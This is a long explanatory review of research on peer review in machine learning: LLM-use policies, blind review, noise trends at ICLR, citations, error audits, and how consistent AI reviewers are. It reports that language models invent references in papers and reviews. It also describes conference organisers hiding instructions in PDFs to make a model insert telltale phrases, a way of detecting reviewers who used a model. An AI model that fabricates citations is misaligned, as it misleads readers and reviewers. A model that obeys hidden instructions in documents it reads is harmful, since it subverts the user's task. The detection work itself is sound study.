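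Some reviewers of the permissive-policy papers were bound by the conservative policy, which weakens this comparison. The second comparison avoids the problem by randomly assigning 1,008 reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one, then comparing their reviews of the same papers. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer of each kind, the scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.07. The permissive reviewers again wrote slightly more, by about 200 characters, but area chairs rated the two sets of reviews equally.

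In an anonymous survey after the review process, many reviewers admitted breaking the rules. Of those who said they were under the conservative policy, 22.5% reported using a language model anyway. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the PDFs to make a model insert particular phrases into a review. This flagged about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, far below the rate reported in the survey, even though the survey left out reviewers who had been caught.

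The assignment still changed what reviewers did. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified 48% of a sample of reviews by reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative rules as human-written, compared with 35% for those assigned to the permissive rules. Such detectors make mistakes, but the difference suggests that the near-zero effect on scores is not just a result of everyone ignoring the rules.

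The experiment measured the effect of a policy that many reviewers broke. A total ban that everyone obeyed, or a policy that let models write whole reviews, might have had a different effect. Kim and colleagues also had no measure of whether the reviews were accurate, only the area chairs' opinion of them.

### Authors' names and reputations

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment that compared the two at the Conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM). The researchers split the reviewers at random into two pools and gave each of 500 papers two reviewers from each pool. Only one pool could see the authors' names and institutions.

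Tomkins and colleagues then estimated how much a prestigious author raised the odds of a favourable score from a single-blind reviewer, given the paper's scores from the double-blind reviewers. A famous author, meaning one with at least three earlier WSDM papers and a hundred papers overall, multiplied the odds by 1.63. An author from a top university multiplied them by 1.58, and one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. A paper with a 30% chance of a favourable score would have a 41% chance with a famous author and a 47% chance with an author from one of those companies. For papers with a female author the multiplier was 0.78, but in this experiment alone that could be due to chance. Single-blind reviewers, who saw authors' names, also bid to review 22% fewer papers than double-blind reviewers did, and their bids favoured papers from top universities and companies.

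These estimates may be too high. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) argues that the statistical test can show bias where none exists. One reason is measurement error. The correlation between the two double-blind reviewers' scores was only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of a paper's quality. If famous authors tend to write better papers, the average will miss some of that extra quality, and the test will count it as an effect of the authors' names. Letting single-blind reviewers see names when they bid on papers can also inflate the estimates, because the same paper may then get different kinds of reviewers in the two pools.

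A later trial, *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), avoided the first problem by using a single manuscript. For the trial, a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known colleague at the same university. Both also co-wrote the study. Nobody had posted or presented the paper beforehand, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or nobody.

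| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua (early-career researcher) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. These differences are much larger than those at WSDM, but they come from one paper in another field, and the contrast between its two authors was extreme.

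The name in the invitation also affected how many people agreed to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who agreed after an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who learned his name only from the manuscript. Among them, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

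Other evidence on prestige is mixed. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Hiding names made little difference for authors from the top and bottom institutions, but those from mid-ranked institutions did better when referees could see their names. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) compares 5,027 submissions to ICLR from before and after it adopted double-blind review in 2018, and finds that the scores of the most prestigious authors fell. ICLR did not assign papers to the two systems at random, so other differences between the years may have contributed.

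A famous name can be evidence that a paper is good, so a reviewer who uses it is not necessarily making a mistake. But the acceptance then partly reflects the authors' reputation, which most readers can see for themselves. Double-blind review makes the verdict more useful as separate evidence, as long as the reviewers don't know whose paper they are reading. They may well know if the authors have posted a preprint. Anonymity can fail even without a preprint. Tomkins and colleagues cite work in which a program identified who had written anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time.

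### Agreement and correctness

Duplicate review measures the reliability of decisions, and randomising a rule measures the rule's effects. Neither measures validity, because the organisers had no independent record of which papers were correct or important. If both committees overlook the same false theorem, that counts as agreement in a duplicate review. Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistency, because a kind of paper that one committee wrongly dismisses may get a fair reading from the next.

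Research on peer review in other fields has the same gap. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, examined 52 published experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies, and notes that none could compare reviewers' judgments with a paper's true quality. Many changes to the process affected how people behaved but had little effect on their verdicts, as at ICML 2026. Boudreau concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking the rest. The disagreement over NeurIPS spotlights fits the claim about ranking, but the claim about filtering is harder to confirm with duplicate reviews, because the reviewers themselves decide what counts as unacceptable.

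The manuscript in the Nobel trial was the same in every condition, so the authors' names must have caused the very large differences in the rejection rate. But even this trial does not show whether the paper deserved to be rejected.

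## What public review records show

Duplicate reviews take a lot of work and are rare, so researchers follow peer review from year to year using the scores and decisions that conferences publish. Most of this evidence comes from ICLR. Kuznetsov and colleagues studied reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review (a shared review system for computational linguistics conferences), and note that only ICLR releases all its reviews. ACL Rolling Review publishes reviews only for accepted papers, and only if the authors and reviewers agree.

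When NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors seldom choose to publish the reviews. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 but only 268 rejected ones. Their sample has 17 accepted papers for every rejected one, although NeurIPS rejected about four papers for every one it accepted. The sample would therefore give far too high an estimate of the chance of acceptance at a given score.

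ICLR's review site keeps only the latest version of each rating, so when a reviewer changes a first-round rating, the original usually survives only if someone had already copied it.

### Two estimates of the trend at ICLR

In November 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues fitted the latent-quality model to first-round ratings from five years of ICLR. The estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell every year, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. They then simulated conferences using each year's review noise, rating scale and number of reviews. Each simulated conference accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average scores, about the share ICLR accepted in 2024 and 2025. By their definition, a paper deserved acceptance if it was in the top 32% by latent quality.

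These results can be converted into likelihood ratios. Before the decision, the odds that a paper belongs are 32 to 68. In the 2023 simulation, 67.5% of accepted papers belonged, so acceptance raised the odds to 67.5 to 32.5, a likelihood ratio of 4.4. By 2027, the share had fallen to 58.5% and the ratio to 3.0.

| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews | Accepted papers that belong | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Top-tenth papers rejected |
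|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 4.4 | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 4.1 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 3.9 | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 3.8 | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 3.0 | 25% |

All of these figures except the number of papers come from the model. Nobody has counted the good papers that ICLR rejected. The model also selects papers by first-round average alone, whereas ICLR's area chairs decide after the authors have replied. This simplification is not too far from reality, since three-quarters of the papers in ICLR's 2025 programme would have been the same if the conference had selected them purely by first-round average.

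If a reader already gave a paper a 50% chance of being in the top tenth, an acceptance would have raised that to 82% in 2023 and to 75% in 2027. The effect of a rejection changed more. In the 2023 simulation, a rejection cut the odds that a paper was in the top tenth to about a sixth of their previous value, compared with about a third in 2027.

A month earlier, Huang had published an apparently opposite result. Huang fitted the same kind of model to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, then simulated two committees judging each paper. With each year's usual number of reviewers, the committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of the papers that had received a decision. The disagreement rate rose by about 0.25 percentage points a year, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

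Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors did not withdraw. The method gave 21.9% with four reviewers per paper and 24.0% with three, so it probably understates disagreement. One likely reason is that the simulated area chairs follow the scores mechanically. When Huang added randomness to their decisions, the four-reviewer figure rose to 25.7%.

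Huang found no clear trend, but that is also only weak evidence that nothing changed. With nine yearly figures, Huang could reliably detect a change in the papers' share of score variation only if it was at least 0.022 a year. Arbuzov and colleagues report a fall of about 0.02 a year, which Huang could have missed.

### Why the estimates differ

The two studies agree when they use the same kind of rating. Huang used final ratings, as they stood after the discussion, and the estimates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are equivalent to review noise of 1.30, 1.44 and 1.34. Arbuzov and colleagues got 1.31, 1.42 and 1.34 from final ratings for the same years. In the first-round ratings for those years, the noise was two to three times as high and rose from 2.73 to 3.58.

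Final ratings agree more than initial ones because reviewers raise their scores. Among ICLR 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper was 0.15 before the discussion and 0.33 afterwards. Reviewers raised 30% of the ratings and lowered 1.5%. Ratings well below a paper's other ratings were the most likely to rise, and the gain in agreement came almost entirely from papers that ICLR later accepted.

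Reviewers who changed their scores may have been correcting mistakes or deferring to their colleagues. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the effect of deference alone, using reviewers who changed their scores as often as real ones with the same starting position but learned nothing new about the paper. The correlation between reviewers' scores rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Agreement can therefore rise while accuracy falls, so first-round ratings are the better guide to how much an independent reading reveals about a paper. The simulation does not show that discussion makes ICLR's decisions worse, because real replies from authors contain information.

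Leaving out withdrawn papers makes the remaining decisions look less consistent, because any two committees would reject most of the withdrawn ones. Huang left them out of the main analysis because they never received a decision. His data for 2017 contain no withdrawals, but authors withdrew a quarter of ICLR 2025 papers, mostly ones with low scores. With the number of reviewers fixed at two and withdrawn papers left out, disagreement rose by a statistically significant 0.62 points a year. Including them reduced the rise to 0.21 points a year, so about two-thirds of it came from leaving them out. The trend at the usual number of reviewers was flatter partly because ICLR moved from three reviews per paper to four in 2021.

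This problem cannot explain the decline that Arbuzov and colleagues found, because they included withdrawn papers wherever the records gave their ratings. The data for 2027 omit 492 papers that authors had withdrawn by early November, but a second archive has ratings for 190 withdrawn papers, and including them lowers the estimated noise only from 4.21 to 4.14.

Huang's data stop in 2025, before the steepest fall. For 2027, ICLR replaced its six rating levels with four, and by 6 November 2026 it had 3.1 reviews per paper, down from 3.9 the year before. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the effects of noisier reviews, fewer reviews and the coarser rating scale, changing one at a time. In their simulation, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. Noisier reviews account for 0.7 points of that fall, fewer reviews for 2.5 to 3.1,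 and the coarser scale for 1.6 to 2.2. The last two figures are ranges because they depend on the order in which the changes are made.

With three reviews on a four-level scale, many papers have the same average. In the simulation, 21% of papers sat exactly on the acceptance line and were accepted or rejected at random. In reality, an area chair would choose between them after reading the reviews, so the loss may be smaller. Reviews that arrived after 6 November would also reduce it. ICLR could undo most of the 2027 drop by returning to a finer scale and a fourth review, though Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the extra reviews would take about fifty years of working time.

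The gradual decline between 2023 and 2025 came instead from range restriction, as the papers' scores moved closer together. The share of ratings that were an 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. Either a larger share of submissions was middling, or reviewers became reluctant to give high marks. Low ratings stayed near a third of the total, which is some evidence that reviewers did not become harsher in general.

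### Whether reviews have become worse

Researchers often complain that reviews have deteriorated. In January 2026, Kuznetsov and colleagues tested this on samples of up to 1,000 reviews from each year at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review. Programs measured each review's length and counted its separate points, its requests to the authors and its references to particular sections or figures. Language models rated how easily authors could act on the comments and how clearly the comments related to the paper. The average of these six measures correlated with human ratings of the same reviews at 0.5 to 0.8.

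Neither the median review nor the worst tenth showed a consistent decline. Very bad reviews also appeared in earlier years. The lowest-scoring one, from ICLR 2019, gave a marginally favourable rating and said only "I will add it tomorrow".

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that people may notice more bad reviews simply because there are more reviews. If one review in ten is poor, ICLR's first round produced about 1,800 poor reviews in 2023 and 12,500 in 2027. The researchers' measures would not detect a decline in accuracy.

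### What the same score means in different fields

Papers with the same review score can have very different acceptance rates depending on their topic. Xu and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 50,289 papers from ICLR 2021 to 2026, which they sorted into topics by title and abstract. Overall acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. Among papers with an average score near 5, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% for the five most successful topics and 6.6% for the five least successful.

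That eightfold gap exaggerates the usual difference between topics, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They picked the extremes from 55 topics and pooled six years in which scores shifted. For the twenty topics they list separately, median scores fell by about a point between 2025 and 2026, while ICLR's overall acceptance rate fell only from 32.2% to 28.5%. A 5 was therefore a better score in 2026, so pooling the years favours topics that became popular recently.

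In 2026 alone, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.2 percentage points for papers scoring near 5. Chance could produce much of this gap. If two topics had 100 papers each and the same true acceptance rate of 30%, their observed rates would typically differ by about four points. Xu and colleagues' more careful test counted each paper once and allowed the link between score and acceptance to vary from year to year. A paper's topic still helped predict whether it was accepted, but the evidence is only moderate (p = 0.028).

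The differences may be fair. An area chair may know that reviewers in one field score harshly, or may learn something from the written reviews that the scores don't reflect. Readers can better judge a paper's score by comparing it with those of other papers from the same year and, if possible, on the same topic.

Xu and colleagues did not measure theory papers as a category, but they note that reviewers may judge theory by its proofs and generality, and empirical work by the breadth of its experiments, so one number summarises different kinds of evidence. Two of their topics include a good deal of theory: gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters, and bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. In 2026, ICLR accepted 34.9% of 275 papers on gradient descent and 32.9% of 76 papers on bandits, both above the overall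 rate of 28.5%. These rates don't suggest that ICLR treats theory badly, but both topics also include experimental papers, and the difference for bandits could easily be due to chance.

### Review scores and later citations

One way to test reviewers' judgments is to see which papers other researchers later use. Cortes and Lawrence did this for NeurIPS 2014 in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Seven years after the conference, they looked up the citation count of each accepted paper and searched for the rejected ones under similar titles. They then compared the logarithm of the citation count with the average review score, adjusted for reviewers who marked harshly or leniently.

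Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and this restricted range lowers the correlation. If NeurIPS had accepted exactly the top quarter of papers by score, and the relationship between scores and citations was the same for all papers, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among the accepted papers. Chance could plausibly account for the rest of the gap. Cortes and Lawrence also failed to find 584 of the rejected papers, many of which probably had few citations or never appeared.

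Two other answers on the 2014 review form predicted citations better than the score did. Among accepted papers, reviewers' judgments of whether a paper could have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains the correlation with confidence, since it makes reviewers more confident and probably makes a paper easier for others to use.

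Later studies also found weak correlations between review scores and citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations among accepted papers of 0.12 to 0.19 for each year of ICLR from 2018 to 2023, and 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 for 1,000 accepted papers. At a correlation of 0.15, an accepted paper that scores one standard deviation above average has about a 56% chance of getting more citations than the median paper. Scores are therefore little help in finding the influential papers among those accepted.

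Authors seem to know things about their own papers that reviewers miss. In 2023, ICML asked authors who had submitted several papers to rank them. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over the next 16 months as those they ranked lowest, and the rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. This held for both accepted and rejected papers. Authors may also have promoted their favourites more, which would make their rankings partly self-fulfilling.

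Best-paper awards at conferences are a slightly different test, because committees choose from work that reviewers have already approved. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared 74 award-winning papers with 370 others from the same conferences and years, using a citation measure designed to isolate a paper's causal influence on later work. The correlation between winning and influence was 0.35. It was 0.64 for "test of time" awards, which conferences give to older papers, but those committees could already see how often the papers had been cited.

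*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured disruptiveness, which is meant to capture how far a paper redirects later research. A paper can attract many citations without doing this, by extending a popular line of work. Among 22,302 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, the average review score had almost no correlation with disruptiveness. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% compared with 9.5%). The result is less certain for the most recent papers, which have had little time to redirect other research.

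### Why citations cannot settle the question

Citations are weak evidence of whether a paper is correct. Researchers cite a paper because they use its dataset, compare their method with it, or want to criticise it, and most do not check its results first. A flawed experiment on a popular model may receive many more citations than a sound theorem in a small field. Kuznetsov and colleagues add that citation counts depend on how popular the topic is and how heavily the authors promote their work. Correlations between review scores and citations, whether low or high, are therefore not evidence of how well reviewers catch errors.

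Acceptance itself also brings citations, because an accepted paper gets a presentation, a place in the proceedings and the conference's name, which attract readers. If accepted papers are later cited more than rejected ones, the decision itself may explain some of the difference, and reviewers would get credit for predicting attention they had helped create. Cortes and Lawrence largely avoided this problem by analysing accepted and rejected papers separately, although many of the rejected papers later gained the prestige of another conference.

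Comparing papers just above and just below the acceptance line would help separate the two effects. Chance largely decides which of these papers get in, so a large gap in their later citations would probably be due to acceptance.

### Rejected papers that became important

Cortes and Lawrence report that the most-cited paper NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted, but they do not name the paper. One paper NeurIPS rejected that year was *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. It describes how to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is now a standard way to make models cheaper to run. Dean recalled that reviewers thought the paper unlikely to have a significant impact.

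In 2020, ICLR also rejected the RoBERTa paper, which showed that Google's language model BERT performed much better when trained for longer and on more text. Reviewers doubted that this was novel enough. Their doubt was reasonable, since the paper's main contribution was to train an existing design properly. But it became one of the most cited papers in language processing, so ICLR may have underestimated its importance even if it judged the novelty correctly.

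In 2024 the ICLR conference rejected the paper on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Three reviewers gave the paper scores of 8, 8 and 6, but the fourth gave it a 3. Later that year the paper won an outstanding paper award at the Conference on Language Modeling.

Such cases show that reviewers can reject important work, but not how often they do. People retell these cases because the papers later succeeded. They rarely discuss the thousands of papers that were rightly rejected, or the accepted papers that had little influence. Estimating an error rate would require a full list of submissions and a definition of importance chosen before looking at the results.

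A large conference would produce many famous rejections even if its decisions were fairly accurate. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2024, the conference rejected 15% of the papers in the top tenth, or about 100. At half that rate, it would still have rejected about 50.

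## What human and machine reviewers miss

Citations are weak evidence of correctness, so researchers have to look for errors directly to learn whether reviewers catch them. They can audit papers that passed review, or plant errors in papers and see which reviewers notice. The same tests apply to the language models that conferences have begun to use as reviewers.

### Mistakes in accepted papers

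In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen published papers. Of these, 1,600 came from ICLR (2018 to 2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, or TMLR (2022 to 2025). The model first listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second pass removed false alarms and marked a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change some results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that was not obvious.

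The program flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and 4.7 per paper on average. Many were harmless. One robotics paper, for example, gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. The program flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

The researchers checked all 316 possible mistakes the program had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. To measure how many mistakes it missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The program found 60% of these, so the true number of mistakes per paper is probably higher than its count.

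The figures for serious ("substantive") mistakes are less reliable. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the program classified 76 as serious and the researchers 86, but they agreed on only 62. If the program's serious flags are false alarms as often as its other flags, about two-thirds of them point to real, serious mistakes. The share of NeurIPS papers with a serious mistake would then fall from 31% to a little over 20%, not counting mistakes the program missed.

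The mistakes counted as "substantive" also vary widely in severity. One paper overstated the size of a public dataset a hundredfold, which misleads readers but may not affect the result. In another, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Bianchi and colleagues say most of the mistakes leave the main conclusions intact. They did not count the papers whose central claim fails, though the share is probably far below 20%.

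Mistakes became more common over time, rising from 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The rise also appears when the program reads only the first ten pages, so longer appendices cannot fully explain it. TMLR's overall average is high partly because its sample is more recent. In 2025 its papers averaged 5.5 mistakes, between ICLR's 5.2 and NeurIPS's 5.9, so the journal had no clear advantage over the conferences.

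The audit shows that errors get through review, but it cannot show how many errors reviewers stop, because Bianchi and colleagues did not examine rejected papers. Acceptance is evidence of correctness only if rejected papers contain serious mistakes more often than accepted ones. ICLR publishes its rejected papers, and running the program costs less than 50 cents per paper, so this comparison would be cheap.

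Repeating the work is a harder test than reading the paper. In 2019 the computer scientist Edward Raff reported trying to implement the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code, and succeeding with 63.5% of them. A failure may only mean that the paper left out a detail, but a reader still can't build on the method. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, so the figure may not hold for current work, which more often comes with code.

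### References that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and an invented reference is easy to confirm because the cited paper cannot be found. GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text, has searched conference papers for them. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that in December 2025 GPTZero identified more than 50 hallucinations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and that several human reviewers had missed them. In January 2026 GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned, or about 1%.

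An invented reference rarely affects a paper's result, but it shows that the authors did not read everything they cited and that no reviewer looked it up or thought it worth reporting. Reviewers may reasonably spend their time on the argument instead. Still, looking up a reference takes a minute and checking an experiment can take weeks, so readers should not assume that the reviewers checked the experiments.

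Invented references also turn up in reviews. During the review process for its 2026 conference, ICLR told authors who received reviews containing many invented references or false claims to send the evidence confidentially to their area chairs.

### AI-written papers under review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tested human reviewers with papers written entirely by a machine. Its AI Scientist system proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. In 2025 the company's staff picked three of the system's papers and sent them to an ICLR workshop on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. The organisers, who had agreed to the test, told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones.

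One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as it had agreed with the organisers.

The company noted that workshops accept about 60% to 70% of submissions, while the main conferences accept 20% to 30%. Its own staff judged that none of the three papers was good enough for ICLR's main track, and they found citation errors, including one that credited a famous neural network design to the wrong author. One of the three papers was accepted, which is below the usual workshop rate. The test therefore showed that a machine-written paper could pass light review, but not that the system's papers were as good as the average human submission.

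Stanford hosted Agents for Science, a conference for AI-written papers, where three AI reviewers assessed every paper and human reviewers assessed some. The blog post *can ai replace human paper reviewers* analyzed the conference's 315 papers and found that the three AI reviewers disagreed widely about the same papers. Language models did most of the analysis, so the finding needs a more careful check.

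Sakana had permission and told everyone afterwards. Conferences now also receive AI-written papers whose authors do not disclose that AI wrote them. In the 2026 cycle, ICLR had its area chairs look for such papers and for irresponsible reviewers, and planned to report publicly on the papers it rejected as a result.

### How consistent machine reviewers are

Kim and colleagues found that some human reviewers at ICML 2026 relied on language models despite a ban. Machine reviewers are appealing partly because they might be less erratic than people. The simplest test is to have one review the same paper repeatedly.

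Yang, Li and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review the same papers repeatedly in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026). According to Voss, they collected nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers, ten per paper from each model. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. For two other OpenAI models, the figure was in the low thirties. Depending on the model, the ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

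Ten identical scores is a demanding standard, though Voss considers missing it a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. A model with a 94.5% chance of giving its usual score each time would give that score all ten times for only 57% of papers. *Style over Substance?* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread directly by having six models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of the repeated scores was about half a point for four of the models, but 1.24 points for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

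In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the design of the NeurIPS two-committee experiments to AI reviewers and concluded that their system was reliable. Such results are hard to compare with those for human committees, because a model that judges a paper twice is more like one person rereading it than like two people reading it separately.

Different models agree much less. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), several models rated the same 150 papers. Four rated 80% to 99% of the papers a weak accept or better, while two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet and Haiku, did so for 17% and 7%. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. The models also ranked the papers differently, and the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

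A newer version of the same model can reverse most verdicts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave 20 models the ICLR 2027 review form and counted the papers that each rated 3 (weak accept) or 4 (clear accept) on the four-point scale. Of 183 randomly drawn submissions, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62%, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10%. The newer version moved 95 papers from acceptance to rejection and none the other way. Telling both versions that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap.

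Guo traced part of the change to the critiques. After another model rewrote them in neutral language, the newer version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older version's. The two versions still ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57 papers. A conference that used a fixed score as its acceptance threshold would therefore have to reset it for every new version.

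### Consistent and wrong

A reviewer can be perfectly consistent by giving every paper the same rating. GPT-6 Astra nearly did this in Guo's tests, rating 23 of 24 ICLR submissions a 2, a weak rejection. Guo had supplied only the main text, so he repeated the test with the references and appendices. The model gave the same rating to all 22 papers that fitted within its input limit.

Guo then had the model rate papers that had won awards at major conferences. It gave a 1 or a 2 to 18 of the 20 papers it didn't recognise. When he compared accepted and rejected ICLR 2026 papers, the model rated the accepted paper higher 51% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. An editor who relied on these ratings would have rejected most of the award winners, and asking the model again would have produced similarly low ratings.

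GPT-6 Astra gave all the papers almost the same rating, but it could tell them apart to some extent. When Guo asked it to place each paper on a scale from 0 to 100 relative to all submissions, the accepted paper scored higher 72% of the time.

Averaging repeated reviews from one model does not solve this problem. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) averaged up to five ratings per paper from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Agreement with the real decisions stayed at about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging removed the random variation but did not change the model's leniency.

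### Agreement with human reviewers

Combining reviews from different models seems to help less than combining reviews from different people, because the models' errors are more alike. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as those reviewers agreed with one another, but all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of people.

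Shared errors limit how much any panel can improve on a single reviewer. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.3, averaging eight reviewers reduces the error only as much as averaging 2.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would match only 3.3. In the study, even the eight models' combined reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their scores closer together but no closer to the human scores. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

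In the same study, nine models acted as area chairs. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Unanimity among machine reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Results for individual models are more encouraging, at least for ranking. Guo tested how well models predict the average first-round rating of two human reviewers at ICLR 2027. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings correlated with that average at 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. On 119 papers, two OpenAI models reached 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the third reviewer. These leads are not large enough to rule out chance, though Opus's nearly is. Guo has registered a larger test against the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are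 due on 16 December 2026.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found less support for machine scores. It compared six models with human reviewers on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which uses a scale from 1 to 5. Even with the prompt that produced the best correlation, GPT-5.4's scores differed from the human average by 0.69 points on average, about the same as the 0.68 error from giving every paper 2.5. The choice of prompt also made a large difference to GPT-5.4's correlation with the closest human score, which was 0.38 with the best prompt but averaged 0.25 across all five.

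Tests on old papers can overstate a model's reviewing ability if it has memorised their outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone, and correctly named the first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. It could therefore break double-blind review for some resubmitted papers. Guo also found that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers it reported recognising, while its acceptance rates on comparable papers implied only five acceptances. Three of the 11 had been rejected and one withdrawn.

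All these studies judge machine reviews by how closely they match human ones, although human reviewers often disagree and miss errors. A model that found a fatal flaw nobody else had noticed would be scored as less accurate. Agreement with people mainly shows whether a machine could stand in for an extra human reviewer.

### Planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in a paper know exactly what is wrong with it, so they can measure how many errors reviewers miss. In a trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent reviewers papers that each contained nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper.

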